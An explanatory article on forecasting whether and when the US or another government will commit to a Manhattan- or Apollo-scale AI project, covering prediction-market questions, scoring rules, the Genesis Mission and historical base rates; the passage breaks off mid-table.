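# Forecasting when a government or consortium will commit to a large AI project

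## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Since 2020, forecasters and AI researchers have asked whether and when a government will launch an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. They usually have in mind a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. Launching one would be a political decision, so the tools for forecasting it come mostly from the study of political prediction and partly from AI research.

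On 20 July 2020, a user named Anthony posted an early version of the question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, on Metaculus, a website that pools its members' predictions. The question closes in 2050. At the end of December 2024, the 71 members who had answered gave a median date of May 2028, with a quarter of the probability before October 2025 and 18.5% after 2049. By late October 2026, there were 91 answers, with a median of 19 February 2028 and a range from July 2026 to July 2033. July 2026 had already passed, which suggests that some members had not updated their answers (or that they believe a project has quietly begun).

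In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he expected officials to come to see AGI as a decisive military technology. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, created a market based on his prediction, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, and in December 2024 its probability was 40%.

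On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 and which can only advise, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China.

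A project on "the scale of the Manhattan Project" would cost about $122 billion in its peak year in today's economy, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which puts the bomb programme's peak at 0.4% of US GDP. It puts NASA at the height of Apollo at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives about 0.4% a year for both programmes. The Apollo estimates probably differ partly because Berg and Ho used peak spending and counted all of NASA.

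Chessen and Martell pointed out that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with a single product, while Apollo was public and civilian, and they prefer Apollo as the template. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, went further and argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Secrecy matters to forecasters because a secret project could begin years before anyone outside it could confirm the date.

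### The forms a project could take

Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted the possibilities for the United States into five forms in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, their report on a forecasting workshop in 2025. Other writers have proposed a project that several countries would share, which makes six:

- In a government laboratory, the work runs from start to finish at an institution that a public agency owns or manages, such as the Naval Research Laboratory.
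- A single contractor is one private company that willingly signs with the government and builds the system in its own laboratory.
- A consortium brings two or more laboratories, public or private, into one project that the government coordinates.
- Nationalisation means that a company begins the project and a government laboratory takes it over and completes it.
- Under legal compulsion the government forces one company to build the system, for instance through the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private production.
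- In a joint project of several states, the governments of more than one country sponsor the work and oversee it together.

The wording of the last item follows *An international project to develop AGI* by the research organisation Forethought, which is itself mainly interested in a coalition of democracies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for states that would have more influence together than alone. It cites as precedents the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

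Real arrangements may fall between the forms. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected something smoother, perhaps a joint venture between the large cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government, set up through defence contracts. That would count as a consortium on the list above, even if every participant called itself a contractor. The distinction matters for a forecast because a decision that can skip Congress can come much sooner. One participant in the 2025 workshop said that most forms would need Congress to approve massive spending, whereas a consortium might need only coordination.

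### Why the decision is hard to forecast

Someone forecasting a national AI project has only a few past programmes to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster has thousands of past days. The two programmes that gave the question its name began about twenty years apart, in the mid-twentieth century. Forecasters also have to judge whether past programmes resemble an AI project closely enough to be informative.

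No law requires a government to decide on an AI project by a particular date, or at all, so forecasters also have to predict whether and when a decision will come. In a forecast of the American presidential election, the date is already set for November 2028 and only the winner has to be predicted. Each year without a decision on an AI project is weak evidence that none is coming, but one could still be made the following spring. This uncertainty about timing shows in the Metaculus answers of December 2024, which spread half of the probability over more than thirteen years and placed the rest outside that span.

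Forecasting is also harder because so few people are involved. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's efforts on very advanced AI. Its four leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the announcement as reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the body has no statutory authority. The announcement included no budget and no system to build, so the Force falls short of a Manhattan Project. But when these six people matter this much, one resignation or change of mind can shift the odds of a commitment, and outsiders will often learn of it late.

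Elections can change the circle altogether. A month after the announcement, Democrats won at least 252 of the 435 House seats and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, which gave the count with some House races still uncalled. The article is an opinion piece critical of the administration, but the seat counts are easy to check. A project that needs an appropriation would have to get it from that Congress. Participants in the 2025 workshop had named the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections as particular sources of uncertainty.

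Forecasts of government decisions can affect those decisions, because officials read them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warned that overconfident claims about a coming US project could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because other countries might start their own projects in response and set off an arms race. One workshop participant cited the commission's 2024 recommendation as a reason to think a government project more likely. If officials then read the workshop's result as a sign that a project is coming, the recommendation will have influenced them twice, once directly and once through the forecast. Policy researchers are also placing what Anderson-Samways and Delaney called implicit bets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, sets out seven safety features for a project under direct US government control, and a government that already has such plans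 may find it easier to start. A widely publicised prediction could also make a project less likely by giving opponents time to organise.

### Base rates, hazard rates and conditions

A base rate is how often an event occurred in a set of similar past cases. People mix up two kinds. The rate per case is the share of past technologies that governments built, which helps forecast who will build the next one, while the rate per year is how often governments launched large programmes, which helps forecast when they will launch another. If a hypothetical country had launched three such programmes in 75 years, its yearly base rate would be 3/75, or 4%.

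A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. It can be calculated from prices on a small Manifold market, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. At one point its traders put the chance of a government investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project at 8% by 2026, 42% by 2027, 59% by 2028, 70% by 2029 and 77% by 2030. The chance rises by 34 percentage points between the first two dates. The traders gave a 92% chance that the investment would not have happened before that year, so the hazard rate for the year is 0.34/0.92, or 37%. The same calculation gives 29% for the following year, then 27%, then 23%. The traders therefore thought the investment was most likely to come in that first year and, if it did not, slightly less likely in each year after. Only seven people had traded, so the prices are useful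 for little beyond illustrating the arithmetic.

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. The 2025 workshop's headline figure, 34%, is the chance that a US government-led project builds the first AI system able to speed up leading AI research teams tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Someone who gives that assumption a 50% chance should put the chance of both happening at 0.34 × 0.50, or 17%. Forecasters can easily overlook a condition, even with an organiser in the room. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked who would control a government project if one succeeded, several participants at first missed the "if", and their early answers were invalid.

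Conditional forecasts are useful because they separate disagreements about politics from disagreements about technology. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The questions included the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model, and for many of them the panel had to assume a particular pace of AI progress.

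Launching a project is also a separate event from building the first AGI. In October 2026, Metaculus members' median forecast was for a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project by early 2028, but they gave only an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a government project. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the forecasts are compatible because a government could start late, or start a project and still not build AGI first.

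### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the events to which they gave a 30% probability should occur. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

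The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones. The forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the two, averaged over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 34% scores (0.34 − 0)² = 0.12 if the event does not happen and (0.34 − 1)² = 0.44 if it does.

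| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 34% | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the score that a forecaster can expect on average is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Even a forecaster who knows that the true chance is 34% has an expected score of 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.22, rather than a perfect zero. Aschenbrenner's prediction cannot be scored this way because he gave a date without a probability. Treating it as a forecast of 100% would be harsh, because a miss would then get the worst possible score, 1.00.

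A single outcome is very weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a project a 34% chance while the other gives it 20%. If the project happens, the forecaster at 34% scores better in the table. But the event was only 1.7 times as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one (0.34/0.20), so the observer's confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50% to 63%. If the project doesn't happen, confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to 55%. Neither outcome refutes either forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A single contrary outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

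Telling 34% from 20% with reasonable confidence would take roughly forty comparable events, because in a smaller sample, chance variation could easily hide a gap of 14 percentage points, and there aren't forty national AI projects to count. A conditional forecast may not yield even one data point. If no American laboratory or agency builds the tenfold research system by the end of 2035, the workshop's 34% will never be scored.

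## What counts as a commitment

People can score a forecast only if they agree on whether the event happened, and with government projects they often disagree. A president may announce a project that Congress never funds, or Congress may fund one for years and then stop. For forecasting purposes, a commitment is a decision that gives a named project money, authority and someone responsible for it, making the project hard to abandon. By that test, the American initiatives that people have compared to a Manhattan Project for AI are either commitments to something much smaller or not government commitments at all.

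### From a proposal to money spent

A large American programme usually goes through seven steps. Turning back tends to get more expensive along the way, though not at every step.

| Step | What happens | What it costs to turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An adviser, a commission or a member of Congress recommends the project | Nothing |
| Announcement | The president says publicly that it will go ahead | Some embarrassment |
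| Executive order or law | The president or Congress names the project and puts an office in charge | Little for an order, which a later president can revoke with a signature; repealing a law takes another law |
| Authorisation | Congress permits the spending, often up to a ceiling, but provides no money | Very little, because Congress can simply leave the programme unfunded |
| Appropriation | Congress gives an agency legal power to spend, usually a year at a time | Another vote in mid-year, or just a decision not to renew |
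| Contract | The agency signs with laboratories, universities or companies | Payment for the work done so far and for winding it up |
| Money spent | Contractors hire people, buy equipment and build | Everything already spent, plus a fight with the places that would lose jobs |

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal never went beyond a recommendation. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, described it as an open-ended promise to spend perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars and criticized the commission for giving almost no further detail. An advisory body can be vague because it doesn't have to find the money for what it recommends.

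The easiest mistake for outsiders to make is to treat authorisation as funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Even a signed grant may not be secure. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the administration had terminated or frozen thousands of research grants because, it said, they did not match its priorities.

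The steps can also come out of order. During the war, the Army paid for the Manhattan Project out of larger military budgets, and only a few congressional leaders knew what they were funding. Anyone waiting for a public vote would have dated the project years too late. A trader raised this problem on Manifold's market *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The title is otherwise a good question because it names a step (Congress approves the funding) and a deadline (30 June 2025).

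The probability of a commitment depends heavily on which step counts as one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a president announces a national AI project by 2030. She expects Congress to fund half of announced projects, and two-thirds of funded projects to spend most of their money. Her forecast is then 60% for an announcement, 30% for an appropriation and 20% for a project that spends most of its money. If newspapers quote the 60% and 20% figures without saying which step each refers to, readers may mistake them for conflicting forecasts from two experts.

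### A commitment that Congress broke

President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with a planned ring 87 kilometres around, in January 1987. At that point the Department of Energy had neither a site nor money for construction, so backing out would have cost very little. The department chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas, the following year. Contractors dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel, while the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. The House voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate voted to keep it. In October 1993 Congress cancelled it, after spending about $2 billion, and set aside another $640 million to close it down.

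Once the digging began, the collider was a commitment by any reasonable definition. It had money, authority, a laboratory and a director. Congress cancelled it because finishing it would have cost roughly $9 billion more, even though abandoning it was also costly. A 1986 forecast that the United States would build a giant accelerator was therefore right only if it meant starting the project rather than completing it. For an AI project, the difference between starting and completing could matter within a year or two, because computers lose their value much faster than a tunnel does.

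### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project in the United States. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the Department of Energy leads it, and its purpose is to double scientific productivity within a decade. People have compared it with the Manhattan Project from the start. The order gives it authority, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is responsible for it, but its funding is much harder to determine.

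On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The Department of Energy named its first 278 projects the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, combined the two announcements, describing the pledges as funding 278 projects that officials picked from more than 5,000 applications. By that description, the average would be about $18 million per project.

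But the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) shows that the 278 projects came from a $293 million call for applications, an average of about $1 million each. The largest, in nuclear energy, is to get $60 million over three years. Even if the department spends more than it advertised, most of the $5 billion must be for something else. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, from late November, attributes the pledges to around 15 agencies, so the total probably includes much work outside the department.

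The July announcement also ends with a legal notice that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". The department could still cancel negotiations with any team for any reason. So on the day the White House described $5 billion as committed, the 278 projects had not yet reached the contract step. A second round followed on 8 October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total. These and six smaller awards brought the first year's count to 297.

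**Is the money new?** Probably not much of it is. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told members of Congress in July that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027. Riddle interviewed Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, who learned in January that a federal grant programme he relied on was ending. Isaacs then won Genesis money for a proposal to design genomes with AI, so for him the mission replaced one federal grant with another. One biologist's experience can't settle the matter, and Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang.

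By late November Congress had not passed any appropriation for Genesis for fiscal year 2027, and the department was running at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but FedScoop reported that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November capped Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million.

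The House's energy bill has $8.5 billion for the department's Office of Science. That sum includes support for Genesis, but *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022* gives no figure for it. In October, Fleischmann expected the bill to pass before the stopgap ran out, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. The agencies pledged the $5 billion before Congress had voted on next year's money, so they were pledging either existing budgets or money they hoped to get.

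Industry partners have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. That helps the researchers, but it isn't a government commitment. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the mission and that it can't reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

The Genesis Mission could be counted as one project or as many. It has a single director and a shared computing platform, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build that platform. About 70 organisations have joined the Genesis Mission Consortium, up from about 40 in July. But leadership of the first 278 awards is divided among universities (168), national laboratories (87), companies (19) and non-profit organisations (4).

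A practical test of whether something is a single project is whether officials could cancel one part without ruining the rest. They couldn't have done that with the Manhattan Project, because its bomb designers needed the uranium and plutonium that other sites produced. In the October list, one team is simulating an experimental fusion reactor and another is cataloguing the structures of RNA molecules. Either could stop with little effect on the other. The platform is closer to a single project, but the awards look like an ordinary grant programme with a common theme.

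**Is it aimed at advanced AI?** It mostly uses AI for other purposes. The October awards cover particle accelerators, geothermal reservoirs, enzymes, rare-earth elements and microchips for extreme environments. Some of the teams will build new models for their own fields, but none of the projects is described as an attempt to build a general system that could match people across all kinds of work.

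The language has changed more than the work. In July the department wrote about "AI". On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of super intelligence. By October the department was writing about "Super Intelligence", or "SI", although some of the projects still had "AI" in their titles. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the policy's official website, now calls Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative. A forecaster who searches for federal spending on superintelligence will find hundreds of projects, but almost all would have had a different label a few weeks earlier.

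Genesis therefore counts as a commitment to using AI in science, but a modest one. Abandoning it would disappoint several hundred research teams and embarrass the White House, but a future president could still revoke the order quickly.

### What would make it a Manhattan Project

Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, listed three features that they thought captured what people mean by an AI Manhattan Project: the US government initiates it, it consolidates private companies' AI resources, especially their computing power, and total investment in computing reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They did not specify how secret the project would be or how far it would rely on private companies, and they said they were not predicting that one would happen.

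Their dollar figures imply an economy of about $30.5 trillion in July 2025. If GDP is now nearer $32 trillion, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% is about $128 billion a year and Apollo's 0.8% is about $256 billion. The Genesis pledges would be about 0.016% of GDP even if agencies spent all $5 billion in a single year. The mission would need about 25 times that much to match the Manhattan Project's peak.

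Size alone is a poor test of commitment. Berg and Ho projected from sales of Nvidia's chips that American companies would be spending about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, which is close to Apollo's share of GDP. A government's contribution would be to put the country's computing power under one organisation, which they estimated would by itself bring larger AI systems forward by about a year. With Apollo-sized investment as well, they thought a project could carry out a training run by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

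Stargate is large enough to count, but it fails the other tests for a government project. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, who said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. That averages $125 billion a year, almost exactly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. But the initial investors were those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The government put in no money and doesn't own the data centres. There was some consolidation because several companies pooled their resources, but OpenAI's main competitors kept their own computers.

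Stargate was also only at the announcement step that day. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, claimed within hours that the investors didn't have the money, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it. A forecasting question that required only that the president announce a giant AI project at the White House would have resolved yes whether or not the investors had the money.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't fund or build anything. It is voluntary, and the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that withdrew would face little more than bad publicity.

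Unlike Genesis, the Super Intelligence Force, announced five days later, focuses on very advanced AI, but it has no funding, while Genesis has some. If a president decided to launch a project, he could run it from the Force. Until the Force has an appropriation or a large contract, a forecaster should treat it as a sign of interest rather than a commitment.

### The wording of three forecasting questions

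Each of three public forecasting questions uses the words "Manhattan Project", and each would count a different event.

Anthony's 2020 Metaculus question has the loosest title: *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* "Launched" suggests an early step, perhaps an executive order with a budget behind it. "Toward AGI" limits the project's purpose. The comparison to the Manhattan and Apollo projects leaves the required size to judgement, and the title doesn't limit the project to any one country.

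On Manifold, the market on a Manhattan Project before 2029 turns Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction into three conditions, and a US government project must meet all of them:

- At least 200 members of the core AGI research team move to a secure location.
- The project is primarily in the domain of national security.
- The project includes an outlay of a trillion dollars for computing before the market closes.

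The last condition is very demanding. Three years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to about $366 billion, so this market would resolve "no" even if a project matched the Manhattan Project's spending as a share of GDP. One trader commented that the conditions were "very high", and another pointed out that a secret project could make a "no" controversial.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote a much easier question for a set of forecasts he published in 2024, and a user copied it to Manifold. Carlini would count a government investment of $10 billion or more in a single AI project in either the United States or China. The project would not have to be secret or aim at AGI, and any AI-related purpose, including AI safety, would qualify. Nationalising a large laboratory worth more than $10 billion would also count, as would forcing several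 smaller ones to merge. He ruled out a collection of small grants, such as the National Science Foundation giving $10 billion to academics to research whatever they liked. One trader commented that "10B is nothing". The sum is about a twelfth of spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year.

| | Metaculus | Manifold, before 2029 | Carlini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Any | United States | United States or China |
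| What must happen | A project launches | Researchers move and the money goes out | A government invests, nationalises or forces a merger |
| Size | Like Manhattan or Apollo | $1 trillion on computing | $10 billion |
| Purpose | AGI | AGI, mainly for national security | Anything related to AI |
| Genesis Mission | Fails on purpose and size | Fails all three conditions | Fails on size and form |

Genesis comes closest to meeting Carlini's criteria. Its purpose qualifies because using AI for science is an AI-related goal. But the agencies have pledged only half of the required $10 billion, and industry contributions would bring the total to just $7.5 billion. Even another $5 billion from Congress wouldn't be enough if the department distributed it as grants, because Carlini excluded almost exactly that case. A single $12 billion federal computing centre for AI would qualify.

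The same computing centre would not count toward the Manifold market with the trillion-dollar condition. National security is one of Genesis's three stated fields, along with energy and discovery science, but Genesis has not moved 200 AGI researchers to a secure site, and the pledges amount to 0.5% of the required spending.

On Metaculus, the answer depends more on who is judging. Genesis isn't trying to build AGI, so the argument for counting it relies heavily on labels. Someone determined to count it could say that the president launched it on a definite date, that commentators compared it to the Manhattan Project, and that the government now describes it as super intelligence.

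If someone had asked in early 2025 whether the United States would start a national AI programme that people would compare to the Manhattan Project, the answer would now be yes, even though the answer to all three actual questions is still no.

Each added condition also lowers the probability. A forecaster who gives each of the Manifold market's three conditions a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are met, should give all three together only 12.5%. A project that met all three would almost certainly meet Carlini's criteria as well, since it would be a single American AI project costing a hundred times his minimum. So a consistent forecaster can't give the trillion-dollar event a higher probability than the ten-billion-dollar one over the same period.

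The order of difficulty can change with the form of the project. If the government took over a leading AI company tomorrow under emergency powers, without a new appropriation, Carlini's question would resolve "yes" almost at once. People on Metaculus would argue about whether a takeover counts as a launch. The other market would not resolve "yes" unless the project moved its researchers and obtained a trillion dollars.

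Longer rules don't remove this kind of argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, described several disputes from Polymarket, a real-money betting site. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but a market on whether the United States would invade resolved "no", because the rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. Another market was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. An apparent agreement in February 2025 didn't count at first, and then collapsed. In March some people who had bet on "yes" pushed for a new vote, and the market resolved "yes" on the argument that the February agreement had been enough. Traders had to guess both whether a deal would happen and how far it had to get before the judges would count it.

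## Reference classes and base rates

The easiest precedents to find for a national AI project are famous technologies such as the computer and the atomic bomb. Governments built a large share of them, but that share is a poor guide to whether a government will start something new because it includes only completed technologies.

The rate per case is the share of projects that were completed, and the rate per year is the number of projects launched each year. A third base rate, the proposal rate, is the share of serious proposals that governments acted on.

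Suppose that over a century a country finished ten major technologies, and its government led four of them. The government also started a fifth project and cancelled it halfway, as Congress did with the Superconducting Super Collider. Politicians and advisers proposed fifty projects in all, including these five. The completion share is four out of ten, or 40%, the launch rate is five in a hundred years, or 5% a year, and the proposal rate is five out of fifty, or 10%. If private inventors had finished another ninety technologies, the completion share would have been 4%, even though the government had acted no differently. The launch rate and the proposal rate would not have changed, and they bear directly on whether the government will launch a project.

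The completion share does suit the 2025 workshop's question, which was only who would build an American system, assuming that one would appear.

### Thirty-five American innovations

For that workshop, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* grouped 35 technologies developed in the United States into five reference classes. An innovation counted as state-led if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also acquired the result. Buying a finished product or regulating it was not enough.

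| Class | Why an advanced AI system might belong | State-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | It would affect many industries | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | It is hard to build, and a serious field is trying | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | It may cost more than any one company can pay | 78% |
| Past AI developments | It is AI | 23% |

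Anderson-Samways and Delaney took all five lists from other people's work, which made it harder to pick cases that fitted a conclusion. The general-purpose technologies came from a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The megaprojects came from Brian Potter's *The US Megaprojects Database*, published in Construction Physics, and had to cost more than 0.1% of GDP. For past AI they used Epoch AI's list of notable models, keeping American models that Epoch considered historically significant and that had more than 1,000 citations.

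They then removed technologies that other countries had developed wholly or partly. That makes sense for a question about an American system, but it left some classes very small. The general-purpose list lost electricity, the railway, the car and six other industrial-age technologies. The remaining five were probably the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology, in which case 40% would mean two of the five. Classifying one of them differently would change the share by 20 percentage points.

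The computer is an easy case for the rule. In 1943 the US Army backed an untested idea for a room-sized machine to calculate artillery tables, according to Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026). The machine, ENIAC, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and became the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. University engineers built it for the military under contract, so the computer counts as a government project. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers built theirs without the government and sold one to the Army years later.

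Among the state-led cases, consortia and private contractors were the most common forms. No government nationalised a project partway through in any of the 35 cases, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Based on a simple average across the classes, the chance that a state-led project would be under military or intelligence control was 77%, though Anderson-Samways and Delaney hadn't calculated this figure in time for the workshop.

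They built an online tool that lets people weight each class by how relevant they think it is. With equal weights, it gives a 59% chance that the AI system would be state-led, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. (Participants saw the data, and most raised their estimates a little, but they still ended on an average of 34%.)

The five shares average 52%, not 59%. The tool's figure is higher because it comes from a linear regression, which treats membership of each class as a separate yes-or-no feature:

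chance of state-led = *a* + *b*₁(general-purpose) + *b*₂(ambitious) + *b*₃(dual-use) + *b*₄(megaproject) + *b*₅(AI).

Each bracket is 1 if a technology has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The regression finds the values of *a* and the five *b*s that best fit the past cases. For a system that has every feature, the formula adds up all six values.

If the 35 cases were tosses of the same coin, a share of 59% would have a 90% interval of about 45% to 73%. The tool's interval is more than twice as wide, probably for two reasons. It has to estimate six numbers from 35 cases, several of which have more than one feature. It also has to make a prediction for an AI megaproject, and the dataset contains none. A project costing 0.1% of today's GDP would cost about $32 billion, and no past AI model in the dataset cost close to that. The regression therefore has to assume that the effects of size and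 of being AI add together.

Even the range of 21% to 88% understates the uncertainty, because the calculation takes the lists as given and assumes that every case is in the right column.

### Who controlled the aeroplane?

An earlier study produced a much lower figure, 28%, although it used cases that Anderson-Samways had also collected. A research fellow judged that the US government had controlled 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations dated between 1886 and 2023, using fractions where several parties had shared control. Control meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology.

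Much of the gap between 28% and 59% comes from what each figure measures. The earlier list included technologies from other countries, which the US government was very unlikely to control. Its 28% is therefore closer to the chance that the US government controls the first AGI anywhere, while the later 59% applies only if the system is American. The earlier list also had no separate class for megaprojects, which have the highest state-led share in the later dataset.

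Government control of the innovations peaked around 1945 but shows no clear downward trend. The fellow put the innovations in date order, grouped them in threes and plotted the government's share of each group. With only about nine groups, the plot could easily miss a real decline. Many people think there has been one, since nothing today resembles the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

The fellow also checked whether the US share of world research had shrunk. A congressional report had claimed that the US share of research funding fell from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020. The fellow traced the 69% to a diagram that covered only the G7 countries. When the fellow compared seven large economies in each period, the US share fell less, from about 52% to 39%.

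Two other splits gave larger differences. The government controlled 35% of innovations from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those from other years. It controlled three of the eight innovations (38%) whose cost, as a share of the economy, would be more than a billion dollars today, and 24% of the cheaper ones. Counting each expensive case three times, because AI is expensive, raised the overall figure from 28% to 31%. Both splits differ in the expected direction, but with so few cases, gaps of 16 or 14 percentage points would often appear by chance.

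A commenter objected that the coding itself was wrong. The study coded the US government as having no control over the aeroplane or the decoding of the human genome, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War, and the United States started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The fellow replied that the labels were reasonable on average and came from Anderson-Samways, who treated the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane.

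The commenter then pointed out that by this logic nobody could call AI government-controlled, whatever happens next, because a few scientists invented neural networks with minimal government involvement. The US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, the perceptron, which weakens the example, but the general point is right. Governments seem to do little if "the invention" means the first working prototype, and much more if it means the version that changed the world. The fellow answered that no one knows which step will be crucial for AGI, so a mixture of stages is acceptable.

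Recoding the two disputed cases as fully government-controlled would raise the total from 7.7 to 9.7 and the share from 28% to 35%. The later dataset instead excludes the Human Genome Project because it was international. So the same programme could defensibly count as private, as public or not at all.

Neither coding of the aeroplane helps much in forecasting a project launch. A forecaster wants to know how often governments decide to start a project, whereas the Army's wartime contracts were commitments to buy aircraft, made decades after the aeroplane was invented.

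### How often the United States launches a megaproject

Potter's list gives start dates and costs, which makes it possible to calculate a launch rate. It also includes bridges, skyscrapers and football stadiums, which are poor models for an AI project, so the count below uses only the federally funded aerospace programmes and adds the Manhattan Project. It runs from 1938, when the earliest qualifying programme began, to 2026.

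The result depends on what "0.1% of GDP" means. Under a strict rule, a programme's average annual cost over its listed years must be at least 0.1% of GDP. Under a loose rule, its total cost must be at least 0.1% of one year's GDP, measured in the year it finished. Only a sustained national effort can pass the strict rule, but a fairly expensive programme can pass the loose one if it runs long enough.

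| Years | Passes both rules | Passes only the loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–1960 | B-29 bomber (1938), Manhattan Project (1942), SAGE air-defence computers (1951), Apollo (1960) | Atlas missile (1951), Polaris missile (1956), XB-70 bomber (1958) |
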